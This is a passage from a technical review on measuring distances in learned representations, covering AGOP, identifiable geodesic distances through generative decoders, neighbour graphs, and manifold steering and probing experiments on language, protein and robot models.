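Even a correct AGOP can conceal how a model works. Take f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with independent inputs drawn from the standard normal distribution. The gradient is (x2, x1), so the metric at a point is

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2² | x1·x2 |
| x2 | x1·x2 | x1² |

The squares average to 1 and the products average to 0, so AGOP is the identity matrix, which suggests that the model reacts equally in all directions everywhere even though its response varies from point to point. At (2, 0) the gradient is (0, 2), so a small change in x2 moves the output and a small change in x1 does nothing. At (0, 2) only a small change in x1 moves the output. If x1 and x2 were the activities of two genes, one gene would act as a switch for the other, and AGOP would not show it.

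Very different models share this matrix. The function (x1² + x2²)/2, in which the variables don't interact, has the identity as its AGOP, and so does a model with two outputs that copies its inputs. A recursive feature machine that fitted x1·x2 perfectly would therefore keep the Euclidean distance over these two variables. If the data had 48 further variables with no effect on the output, AGOP would give them all a weight of zero. Boix-Adsera and colleagues observed a similar result on a related task with 50 variables, where the label depended on the sign of a product of two, three or four of them. The learned matrix picked out the right ones. AGOP is good at finding which variables a model uses, but it shows little about where or how the model uses them.

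Averaging separately over parts of the data recovers some of the structure. If the inputs to x1·x2 are split by which variable is larger in absolute value, AGOP is diag(0.36, 1.64) where x1 is larger and diag(1.64, 0.36) where x2 is larger. For single-cell data, the natural parts are cell types or stages of development, and a gene whose weight changes sharply between them is a good candidate for study with the full metric at individual cells.

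## Measuring distances through the decoder of a generative model

A *generative model* learns to produce new data that resemble its training data. Many such models draw a point z from a *latent space*, a space of hidden variables that usually has far fewer dimensions than the data. A network called the *decoder* then turns z into an image, a protein sequence or a profile of gene activity. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a second network, the encoder, assigns latent points to existing inputs, so z is an embedding. Most embeddings have no decoder, but when there is one, you can use it to map any path between two latent points into the data space and measure the path's length there.

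Such a remedy is needed because latent distances are unreliable. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same model twice from scratch on the gene activity of brain cells. The cells formed similar clusters both times, but the average distances between cell types changed considerably, so two types could look closely related in one run and distantly related in the other.

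### Why retraining changes the distances

A generative model consists of a decoder f and a distribution over the latent variable z. Two models are equivalent if they produce the same distribution of data. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in all equivalent models. If its value differs between them, no amount of data can determine it.

Probabilistic PCA, a simple case, draws z from a standard normal distribution and passes it through a linear decoder, then adds noise. Rotating z leaves its distribution unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the data can't determine the latent space's orientation. But only the orientation is undetermined, and rotation doesn't affect distances.

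A deep decoder can undo any smooth, invertible warping of the latent space, not just a rotation. Requiring z to follow a standard normal distribution doesn't prevent this. Suppose model A has a two-dimensional latent space, which its decoder lays flat in the data space without stretching. Model B swirls this latent space, turning each point around the origin by an angle of π(r² − 1)/3, where r is its distance from the origin, and its decoder undoes the swirl first. The swirl moves points only around circles, so the round cloud stays exactly as it was. The two models produce the same data, but they disagree about the distance between two cells:

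| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent points of the two cells | (1, 0) and (2, 0) | (1, 0) and (−2, 0) |
| Straight-line distance in the latent space | 1 | 3 |
| Length of that straight line after decoding | 1 | 7.6 |
| Length of the shortest path after decoding | 1 | 1 |

### The shortest decoded path

Syrota and colleagues propose the solution in the last row of the table. They define the length of a latent path as the length of the curve it decodes to in data space, and the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them. This is the geodesic distance under the decoder's pullback metric. In model B, the shortest path is a spiral that decodes to the same segment as the straight line in model A.

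For a smooth decoder, Syrota and colleagues prove that all equivalent models agree on this distance under four assumptions:

1. The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This is a technicality, since one can restrict attention to a very large box.
2. The decoder is injective, so it never sends two latent points to the same output. Otherwise the decoded surface could cross itself, and a data point at the crossing would have two latent positions and two sets of distances.
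3. The decoder's Jacobian has full column rank, so no latent direction has length zero.
4. All the decoders under comparison have the same image, meaning that they trace out the same surface in the data space.

The noise also must not hide differences between decoders. Additive noise with a known normal distribution meets this condition.

The proof treats two equivalent decoders as two coordinate systems for one surface. Every latent point z of model a decodes to a point on the surface, and exactly one latent point of model b decodes to the same place. The rule

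A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

therefore translates one latent space into the other. A path in the first space and its translation in the second decode to the same curve, which has only one length. The shortest path in one space must then translate to the shortest path in the other, and the distances agree. Two maps of the Earth work the same way. The route from Oslo to Rome may be 5 cm long on one and 8 cm on the other, but it covers the same number of kilometres.

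The argument also applies to angles, areas and curvature. Averages need more care because the mean on a curved surface, defined as the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, may not be unique. For the north and south poles of a sphere, every point on the equator is a mean. Equivalent models have the same set of means, but a program that returns only one of them may return a different one each time.

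### Flat surfaces and straight lines

Straight-line distances in the latent space can match distances along the decoded surface everywhere, up to a constant factor, only if the surface is flat, meaning it has zero curvature. This is because such a match would make the pullback metric the same matrix at every point. A sheet of paper is flat in this sense even when rolled up, but a sphere isn't, which is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. Straight-line distances can be wrong even when the surface is flat, as model B's are in the swirl example.

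Syrota and colleagues conclude that Euclidean latent distances are identifiable only for flat surfaces. This is a little too broad, because their proof assumes that Euclidean distances in the latent space match lengths along the surface. Training can fix the latent coordinates in other ways, and straight-line distances are then unique whatever the curvature. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies encoders that learn from pairs of related observations, such as nearby frames of a recording. If the true hidden variables follow a normal distribution and change over time in a suitably regular way, the encoder recovers them up to a rotation. Recovery was worse on recordings of a trained control policy, which break these conditions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to some other distributions, if the hidden coordinates are exactly the quantities that change most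 slowly from one observation to the next. A biologist would rarely know whether cells meet such a condition.

One can also train a model to be flat. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (Palma, Rybakov and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty that pushes the pullback metric M(z) at each cell towards αI, the identity matrix times a learned constant. Straight latent lines then approximate shortest paths, so existing programs that assume straight lines can use them directly. To test this on developing cells, the researchers withheld one time point and predicted its cells from those at the other time points. They measured the error by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the predicted cells would have to move to match the real ones. The penalty reduced this error in gene activity by 3% on human embryoid cells and by 6% on mouse cells during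 reprogramming. Within the latent space, the same measure fell by more than 20% and a second measure by about 10%, but these figures are harder to interpret because the latent spaces with and without the penalty may have different scales. In a dataset of pancreatic cells, a standard program found all six known end states with the flattened model and five without the penalty.

Flattening imposes a geometry instead of discovering one. Palma and colleagues assume a single shortest path between any two points, which suits cells that develop in one direction. They warn that flattening may not suit the cell cycle, where opposite points on a ring have two shortest paths.

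### How to compute the distance

The algorithm of Syrota and colleagues begins with a straight line and bends it:

1. Encode the two inputs as a and b, and join them with the line a + t(b − a), where t runs from 0 to 1.
2. To each coordinate of the line, add a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that is zero at both ends. Its free coefficients determine how the path bends.
3. Decode a series of points along the path γ and compute the path's energy, E = (1/2Δt) Σ ‖f(γ(tᵢ)) − f(γ(tᵢ₋₁))‖², where Δt is the spacing of the points in t.
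4. Adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the energy stops falling, and read off the length of the decoded path.

The program minimises energy instead of length because length doesn't depend on how fast one moves along the path, so minimising it could leave the decoded points bunched together at one end with a long gap at the other. Suppose a path of length 10 has two steps. Its energy is 25 + 25 = 50 if the steps measure 5 and 5, but 81 + 1 = 82 if they measure 9 and 1. As Gruffaz and Sassen explain, a path's energy bounds its length, and the bound is exact when the speed is constant. The path of least energy is therefore a shortest path travelled at constant speed.

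### What the decoder does where there are no data

A decoder produces an output for every latent point, including points in regions where it saw no training data. Suppose the data form a ring and the latent space is a disc. The decoder may compress the empty middle of the disc so much that a path across it is shorter than the path around the ring. If the data are cells or proteins, the shortest path would then pass through ones that don't exist.

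Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, discourage such shortcuts by training several decoders from different random starting weights, with one shared encoder. The decoders tend to agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. The program then computes each step of the path with two decoders drawn at random, one for each end. If μ(z) is the decoders' average output at z and v(z) is their total variance there, the average squared length of a step from z₁ to z₂ is

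‖μ(z₂) − μ(z₁)‖² + v(z₁) + v(z₂).

Disagreement between decoders makes a step longer, so the shortest path bends back towards the data. The researchers first used the same decoder at both ends of a step, which is closer to the theory, but the paths didn't follow the data as closely as they had hoped. They suspect that the decoders were too similar because they had all been trained on the same examples.

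With the stronger penalty, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the penalty's contribution to the energy, because the variances v don't shrink as the steps get smaller. The result is therefore no longer exactly the distance in the theorem, and two such energies are comparable only if they are computed with the same number of steps.

Other researchers have tried different remedies. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages the pullback metrics of several decoders, which corresponds to the milder version with one decoder per step. *A Likely Geometry of Generative Models* (Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty, with a weight chosen by the user, for passing through points to which the model assigns low probability. When the researchers set the weight too high, the paths jumped suddenly from one dense region to another. *Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoders for Warped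 Riemannian Metric Learning and Generative Modeling* (2024) tested shortest paths that used the local metric alone, without such a remedy. On simple test surfaces, these were by far the worst match to the true shortest paths.

### Testing the distances on 30 retrained models

If geodesic distances are identifiable and straight-line ones aren't, the geodesic distances should change less when one retrains the model. Syrota and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training 30 models with different random seeds, each with an ensemble of 8 decoders. They chose 100 pairs of test images and measured the same pairs in every model. For each pair, they computed the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. They then compared the coefficients for the two kinds of distance with a t-test:

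| Data | Model | Latent dimensions | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes of handwritten digits (MNIST) | VAE with an injective decoder | 2 | −8.64 | 1.00 |
| Photographs of faces (CelebA) | Ordinary VAE, possibly not injective | 64 | −22.33 | 1.00 |

The p-value of 1.00 results from an unusual choice of null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject. Researchers normally take "no effect" as the null, so a p-value of 1.00 usually means that an experiment found nothing. Here the null was the result the researchers hoped to find, that geodesic distances vary less. A small p-value would have been evidence against that result. With a p-value of 1.00, the data give no reason to reject it, but they don't establish it either.

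The negative t values mean that the geodesic distances had the lower average coefficient, and at −8.64 and −22.33 they are very far from zero. Running the test in the usual direction would give p-values far below one in a billion. Those p-values would somewhat overstate the certainty, because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and are not fully independent. But the direction of the result is clear, and the histograms of the coefficients agree with it.

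The face experiment matters more for practice than the digit experiment because the face decoder might break the second assumption. The researchers did check the third assumption by confirming that the Jacobian had full rank. In the face model's example paths, the images along the geodesic and along the straight line looked very similar, although the distances differed in stability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from measuring lengths in the data space, whichever path is used.

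The coefficient of variation has two weaknesses as a measure of stability. If one run produces a latent space twice as large as another, all the straight-line distances double, which raises the coefficient even though the relative distances between cells stay the same. Adding a constant to every distance lowers the coefficient without making anything more stable. For example, the distances 8, 10 and 12 have a coefficient of 0.2, and the distances 18, 20 and 22 have one of 0.1. Including a penalty for decoder disagreement in the final distance could have this effect. A good retraining test should therefore also compare the rank order of the distances.

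### Following the branches of a protein family

In *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences*, Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2022) had already applied decoded distances to a scientific question. They trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on the β-lactamases, a family of enzymes that lets bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics. The sequences formed a star in the latent space, with different groups of bacteria on different arms. A straight line from one arm to another crossed an empty region, while the geodesics mostly followed the arms.

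Proteins are sequences of letters, so the researchers had to define a distance between uncertain letters. At each position, the decoder gives a probability to each amino acid. If these probabilities are a₁, a₂, … at one latent point and b₁, b₂, … at another, the expected squared distance at that position is

2(1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ − …).

The value for each position is 0 if both points give the same amino acid with certainty and 2 if they give different ones with certainty. If both give equal odds to the same two amino acids, it is 1, even though the distributions are identical, so uncertainty adds length here too. Ordinary VAEs are often confident far from the data, so the team built a decoder that gives all amino acids equal probability there. With 20 amino acids, each position then contributes 1.9, which makes paths through regions without data long.

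Detlefsen and colleagues retrained the model five times and divided each run's distances by their mean, which removes differences in overall scale. The standard deviation across runs averaged 0.23 for straight-line distances and 0.11 for geodesic ones. This supports Syrota and colleagues' later result, using a fairer measure but fewer runs.

The geodesic distances also agreed better with distances on the family's evolutionary tree, especially at short and medium range. The tree comes from the same kind of sequence data as the model, which weakens this agreement as evidence of new biology. As a simple baseline, the researchers also decoded pairs of latent points into sequences and counted the positions where they differed. They found the geodesic distance to be a reasonable proxy for this count, so someone who wants only a distance between two β-lactamases could start by counting differences.

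Detlefsen and colleagues also examined the path itself, following a geodesic from a member of subclass A1 to a member of subclass A2. Along the geodesic, the preferred amino acids changed at particular stages, mostly at positions that biologists had already linked to the difference between the subclasses. For instance, a cysteine disappeared at position 77, and aspartic acid replaced asparagine at position 136. Along the straight line, the probabilities blended from one end to the other. The geodesic therefore gives a more specific hypothesis about which intermediate proteins are plausible, although the model can't show that evolution took that route or that the intermediates would work.

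Later papers use similar methods. *PepCompass* (2025) uses a decoder's pullback metric to navigate among peptides (short chains of amino acids). *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) examines two-dimensional latent spaces, including one for gerbil calls, and finds shortest paths on a graph of latent points. Moving smoothly through these spaces mostly changed the output smoothly, except at what seemed to be boundaries between classes, where the output changed abruptly.

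### Someone must choose the distance in the data space

Measuring distances through the decoder means choosing a metric in the data space instead of the latent space. Syrota and colleagues argue that this is an improvement, because data usually have units and others can criticize an explicit choice. They also use the data-space distance only for tiny steps along the surface, where it is easier to justify than between distant points.

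The choice can still have a large effect. Palma and colleagues use the Fisher information metric to compare gene counts. For a gene with average count μ and a parameter θ that controls its variability, a small change dμ has squared length

θ · dμ² / (μ(μ + θ)).

With θ = 1, the same small change in the average count is 71 times as long at an average of 1 as at an average of 100. Under Euclidean distance on the averages, the two changes would have the same length. Two labs using these different rules could train identical models and disagree about which cell types are close, and the theorem doesn't determine which lab is right.

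For some models, the distance between two points depends only on how distance is measured in the data space. Syrota and colleagues list diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, among those that satisfy their assumptions. But the usual diffusion model has as many latent dimensions as data dimensions, and *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that if such a decoder matches latent points one-to-one with the whole data space, every shortest path decodes to a straight line. The geodesic distance between two photographs is then the Euclidean distance between their pixels, the same measure that put a cottage closer to a field of cows than to its own side view. This distance is identifiable, but it does not depend on anything the model learned.

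### Nearly equal models

The theorem requires two models to have learned exactly the same distribution, which never happens in real training runs. Nearly equal distributions can still give very different distances, so a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee accurate lengths. Suppose one decoder produces the straight line (z, 0) and another produces (z, 0.01·sin(1000z)). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, and a little noise in the data would hide the difference almost completely, but the rippled curve is about 6.5 times as long. Networks may seldom learn ripples this extreme, and decoding only a few points along the path would skip over them.

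*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves a related result, that two models that predict labels can have dissimilar embeddings even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models is close to zero. A decoder may also not be smooth. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) describes image generators whose output changes abruptly between neighbouring regions of the latent space, with no limit on how fast it changes at the boundary. The measured length of a path across such a boundary may depend heavily on which points along it are decoded.

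Injectivity is the assumption that ordinary VAEs are most likely to violate. The results on faces suggest the method can still help, but Syrota and colleagues have no theorem for this case. One can use an architecture that guarantees injectivity, as they did for the digits. Otherwise, one should measure stability under retraining each time.

### The cost of many shortest paths

Each geodesic distance requires its own optimisation. For 10,000 cells there are about 50 million pairs, so computing all the distances is rarely practical. In low dimensions, a good initial guess helps. Detlefsen and colleagues found that direct minimisation tended to diverge, so they first laid a grid over the latent space, found the shortest route along it, and then refined that route with ten gradient steps. The grid's size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so using one is impractical beyond three.

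*GEORCE* (2025) presents a faster solver, but the solver's running time still rose almost 200-fold between test surfaces of 10 and 1,000 dimensions. Finding a mean takes even more computation, because each candidate needs a path to every data point. *Simultaneous Optimization of Geodesics and Fréchet Means* (2025) used only 10 data points in its tests on VAEs and updated the paths one after another to save memory.

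Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, avoid the optimisation by decoding the straight line between two latent points and measuring the resulting curve. Using only eight points per line, they compared the energies of these curves with those of true geodesics for 100 handwritten digits and 100 photographs, and found rank correlations of about 0.99 and 1.00. The shortcut is useful if one mainly needs the order of the distances, but the guarantee no longer holds, because a straight line in one latent space may be a curve in another. In the swirl example, the shortcut gives 1 for model A and 7.6 for model B, so it is worth checking it against true geodesics on a sample of pairs first.

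### Stable distances can still be wrong

All the retraining tests measure agreement between models that learned from the same data, so they can't detect a bias that the models share. Detlefsen and colleagues found such a bias in a common way of preparing protein sequences. Biologists often align a family to one protein of interest and delete every position at which that protein has a gap. The researchers examined a model trained on such an alignment, built around a β-lactamase of subclass A1. The model reconstructed A1 sequences well but A2 sequences much worse, because the deleted positions held information about the more distant proteins.

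A plot of the latent space did not reveal the error, and retraining with new seeds would have repeated it, because every run would have used the same incomplete sequences. The difference between the subclasses became much smaller only when the researchers retrieved the full sequences, realigned them and kept every position.

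## Fitting curved structure and testing whether the model uses it

Measuring distance along a bent curve or surface without a decoder requires reconstructing its shape from the embedded points. The model may not use that shape to produce its answers, so researchers test whether it does by changing an embedding partway through a computation and observing the output.

Straight-line distance is misleading when a curve bends back towards itself. Suppose 31 cells are spaced evenly in order of age along a horseshoe, a 300° arc of a circle of radius 1. The youngest and oldest cells are 5.24 apart along the arc but only 1 apart in a straight line. The middle cell is 2.62 from each of them along the arc and 1.93 in a straight line. Straight-line distance therefore makes the oldest cell look more like the youngest than like the middle-aged one.

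### Shortest paths through a neighbour graph

Isomap, a method from 2000, measures along the data in three steps:

1. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, and give each link its straight-line length.
2. For any two points, find the chain of links with the smallest total length.
3. Take that total as the distance.

The method uses straight lines only over short distances, where a curve is nearly straight, and it needs no labels.

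Choosing k is difficult. In the horseshoe, k = 5 gives a distance of just over 5 between the two ends, close to the true value. With k = 7, each end's list of neighbours includes the other end, so the graph gains a link across the gap and the distance falls to 1. Other distances between the two arms shrink too, because their paths can use the same link. A few stray points in the gap can also create a short cut. If k is too small, the graph may break into pieces with no path between them, or the paths may zigzag through noise and come out too long. The distances are therefore worth recomputing for several values of k and with some points removed. If a distance drops sharply from one value of k to the next, the new path probably takes a short cut across a gap.

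In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) applied such graphs to the personas a chatbot can adopt. They gave language models about 2,000 descriptions of personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician, and averaged each persona's embeddings over 40 questions. They then tested whether distances predict which of two personas behaves more like a third, where guessing would be right half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and Isomap 65.8%. A graph that also lengthened steps in directions of rare variation reached 68.2%.

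This is a modest gain on a fairly easy test, since the less similar persona was always at least three times as far away in behaviour. The data were also sparse for their dimension. Xu and colleagues estimated about 22 intrinsic dimensions for this model and set k, the number of neighbours, to at least three times that, so each persona's neighbours made up more than 3% of the dataset, too wide a neighbourhood for the graph to follow tight bends.

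### A curve through group averages

If the inputs have labels with a known order, such as ages, one can average the embeddings for each label and fit a smooth curve, usually a cubic spline, through the averages in that order. Distances are then measured along the curve. Averaging removes much of the noise, and the known order keeps the curve from jumping between labels that are far apart in the order but have nearby embeddings. But the method needs labels, and the shape of the curve between the averages is a guess.

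In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used such curves to compare a model's embeddings with its answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple arithmetic questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the last token's embedding at layer 28 of 32, reduced it to 64 principal components, and averaged the results over all questions with the same correct answer. A spline through these averages gave a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

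They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra category for everything else. They measured the gap between two such distributions p and q by the *Hellinger distance*,

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible answer in common. They then correlated distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between embeddings:

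| Task | Distance along the embedding curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Words placed on a 5-by-5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Words placed on a 9-by-9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Position of a car in a video world model | 0.99 | 0.06 |

In the grid and cylinder tasks, each word stood for a place, and the model had to infer the layout from a prompt listing the words visited on a long random walk. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted surfaces instead of curves to the embeddings from these tasks. They conclude that the geometries of the embeddings and the outputs reflect the same underlying concept.

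### How much the correlations show

The correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the averages. Suppose the embeddings of the 91 ages were random points in 64 dimensions, and the outputs were another, unrelated set of random points. Random points in so many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so a curve through them in order of age has steps of similar length. The distance between two ages along either curve is therefore roughly proportional to the number of years between them. The two sets of distances along the curves would have a correlation above 0.99, while the straight-line distances would have a correlation near zero. Plots of the real embeddings show an orderly curve, so they are not random, but a correlation of 0.999 along the curves against 0.36 for straight lines can't establish this.

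The weekday and month results are better evidence of order. For these, Wurgaft and colleagues placed each average on the embedding curve by its angle in the plane of the first two principal components. In a related check, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found that the shortest closed tour through the seven weekday averages follows the calendar. Seven points allow 360 different tours, so this would rarely happen by chance.

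The world-model figures need a different caution. The model predicts the next frame of a video in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. Its embeddings of frames at the left wall and at the goal are close together, so the curve of positions folds back on itself. This makes straight-line distance almost useless, and a nearest-neighbour graph could easily take a short cut between the two ends. The researchers also calculated the "output" probabilities in this comparison from the distances between a frame's embedding and the average embedding for each position, so the 0.99 compares the embeddings with a function of themselves.

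### Moving an embedding along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues' interventions provide stronger evidence. They chose a start and an end, such as Monday and Thursday, replaced the embedding at layer 28 with each of 50 points on a path between the two, and ran the later layers as usual. When the path followed the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the weekdays in order. A straight path made probability jump between distant answers, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single weekday. In the world model, following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while the straight path produced blurred cars and then a jump to the destination. These frames come from the model's own decoder, so they avoid the circularity in the correlation.

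The researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of ordinary outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight one. For ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Across the four language tasks, outputs strayed about 2.8 times as far along straight paths as along curved ones.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the curve. Moving along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's embedding, whereas moving in a straight line replaced the whole embedding with a blend of two averages. Some of the straight path's odd outputs may come from this loss of prompt-specific information. Testing a straight path within the same 64 components would separate the effect of the path's shape from the effect of the lost information.

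Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar pattern for a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the embeddings followed a curve. Moving an embedding straight from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but spread much too widely. Moving it along a spline kept the spread closer to its correct value. One can check the output at each intermediate point, such as 500, against the model's predictions when it is given numbers with that mean.

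### Between the averages

There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, so Gupta and colleagues asked whether the stretches of the weekday loop between the days' averages mean anything. They first moved the embedding of a weekday's name around the loop at layer 2, early in the same Llama model, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed little near each day's average and rapidly between averages. At layer 28 the change was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Activations that close to the output translate almost directly into answer scores, so a smooth response there doesn't show that earlier layers treat the loop as continuous.

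Gupta and colleagues also used the Jacobian to measure the model's sensitivity to small changes. For steps along the loop, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves. For steps in all directions combined, the ratio was only 1.12, and it was 1.01 in GPT-2 XL, an older model. The seven separate states are therefore much clearer along the loop than in other directions.

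Gupta and colleagues next looked for something that the stretches between days might represent, such as the time of day. Earlier work had found that phrases like "early morning" move a day's embedding slightly towards the previous day. They reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3°, compared with at least 44° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the embedding halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large step in another direction, derived from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

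Uncertainty between two days was another candidate. Prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the embedding towards the centre of the loop, along the line between the centre and one of the two days. Even when the prompt favoured neither day, the embedding did not move into the stretch between them.

For weekdays, the data determine seven points and their order, but the length of the curve between neighbouring points depends on the choice of spline. This may not apply to ages or colours, whose values are more finely spaced or continuous. One can test this by leaving out one group, refitting the curve and checking whether that group's average falls on it.

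### A circle that the model does not calculate with

A model can also contain a geometric structure but solve the problem without it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though the months form a circle in its embeddings, and it could have found the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

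Feucht and colleagues showed this by *patching*, or copying part of an embedding from one prompt into another. When they copied the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from a month question into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, led to different numbers. So at this point the model is working with numbers rather than positions in a 12-month cycle.

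They also searched for the circle at the last token, where the model combines the two inputs. They could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to appear by layer 18. So the loops that Wurgaft and colleagues edited at layer 28 hold an answer that the model has already calculated. Their intervention shows that this late geometry controls the model's output, but it doesn't show that the model uses the circle to do the arithmetic.

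### A curve that the model does calculate with

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a case where the curved shape is part of the calculation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts where lines will break in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains.

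When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still read the count almost perfectly from an early layer, with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the counts lie along a straight line.

When numbers are embedded on a helix, a probe can recover them perfectly even though their nearest neighbours are misleading. If the embedding of a number t is (cos t, sin t, 0.1t), a probe that reads the third coordinate recovers t exactly. But the distance between two points half a turn apart is 2.02, while the distance between two points a full turn apart is only 0.63.

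Gurnee and colleagues explain the twisting as a compromise. If 150 counts lay on a straight line with enough room to tell neighbours apart, the largest counts would need very long embeddings. On a curve, all the embeddings can have similar lengths. Ideally each count's embedding would be similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes far more than six dimensions. In six, the cosine similarity between two counts falls below zero as the gap between them grows and then rises above zero again, so a distant count can score higher than a closer one.

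The model uses the curve to compare the current count with the line width, which has a similar curve. One attention head, a component that lets one token draw on another, rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine similarity between matching points is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and nearly 1 after it. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is almost full. Counts arranged in a straight line could not be rotated this way.

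The researchers tested whether the model uses the six dimensions by intervening on them. Removing them substantially harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one example, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average embedding for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions was enough. These averages come from real text, so the test doesn't depend on a spline's estimates. Together with the analysis of the attention head, it is much better evidence that the model uses these dimensions than the probe's accuracy is.

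### What a linear probe misses in a robot

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. Probes could read many relevant quantities from its embeddings, but the shapes behind them differed:

| Quantity | Shape in the embeddings |
|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | A three-dimensional space in which straight paths stay nearly straight |
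| Angle of the wrist | An open arc |
| Distance to the target | Two nearly perpendicular directions, one for under 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm |

Straight-line distance is reasonable for the gripper's position once one has isolated the three dimensions, but not for the wrist. The wrist joint stops just short of a full turn, so its two extreme positions are only 14° apart physically. Their embeddings lie at opposite ends of the arc because the model receives the joint's angle as a plain number that doesn't wrap around.

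For the distance to the target, a single probe fitted to the whole range performed worse than two separate probes, one for short distances and one for long. To check that these two probes relied on different directions, the researchers erased 32 directions that carried information about long distances. The R² for long distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, but a probe for short distances still reached 0.71. A probe uses only a few directions, so its accuracy doesn't show how the embeddings vary along the others.

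The robot study also shows that an edit can reveal that a model uses a geometric structure even when the output moves in the opposite direction. When the researchers changed the wrist angle stored in the embedding, the robot turned its wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. The stored angle describes where the wrist is, so the robot acted to correct a false position. Someone who expected the wrist to follow the edit might have concluded that the intervention had failed, so one should work out beforehand what effect the structure ought to have.

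### Taking the distance from the output

Another approach avoids fitting a curve and measures how much a step changes the model's output distribution. In a language model, the final embedding h gives each token a score, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes out the Fisher information metric for this case:

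G(h) = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W,

where W is the output matrix. A small step v changes the scores by Wv, and vᵀG(h)v is the variance of these changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If every score rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is right because the probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. A step that raises only the first score by 0.1 has length 0.05, while one that raises only the third by 0.1 has length 0.0045. Changes among very unlikely tokens therefore have almost no length under the metric.

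Stretching the stored coordinates without changing the predictions changes Euclidean distance but not this metric, or any other metric taken from the output. Applying this metric to an earlier layer also requires the Jacobian of the layers in between.

The drawback is that the metric reflects only what affects the current output. If the model is almost certain of the next token, nearly every step has almost no length. Two embeddings that both predict "Friday" with near certainty are then almost identical under the metric, even if they hold different information the model will need later in the sentence.

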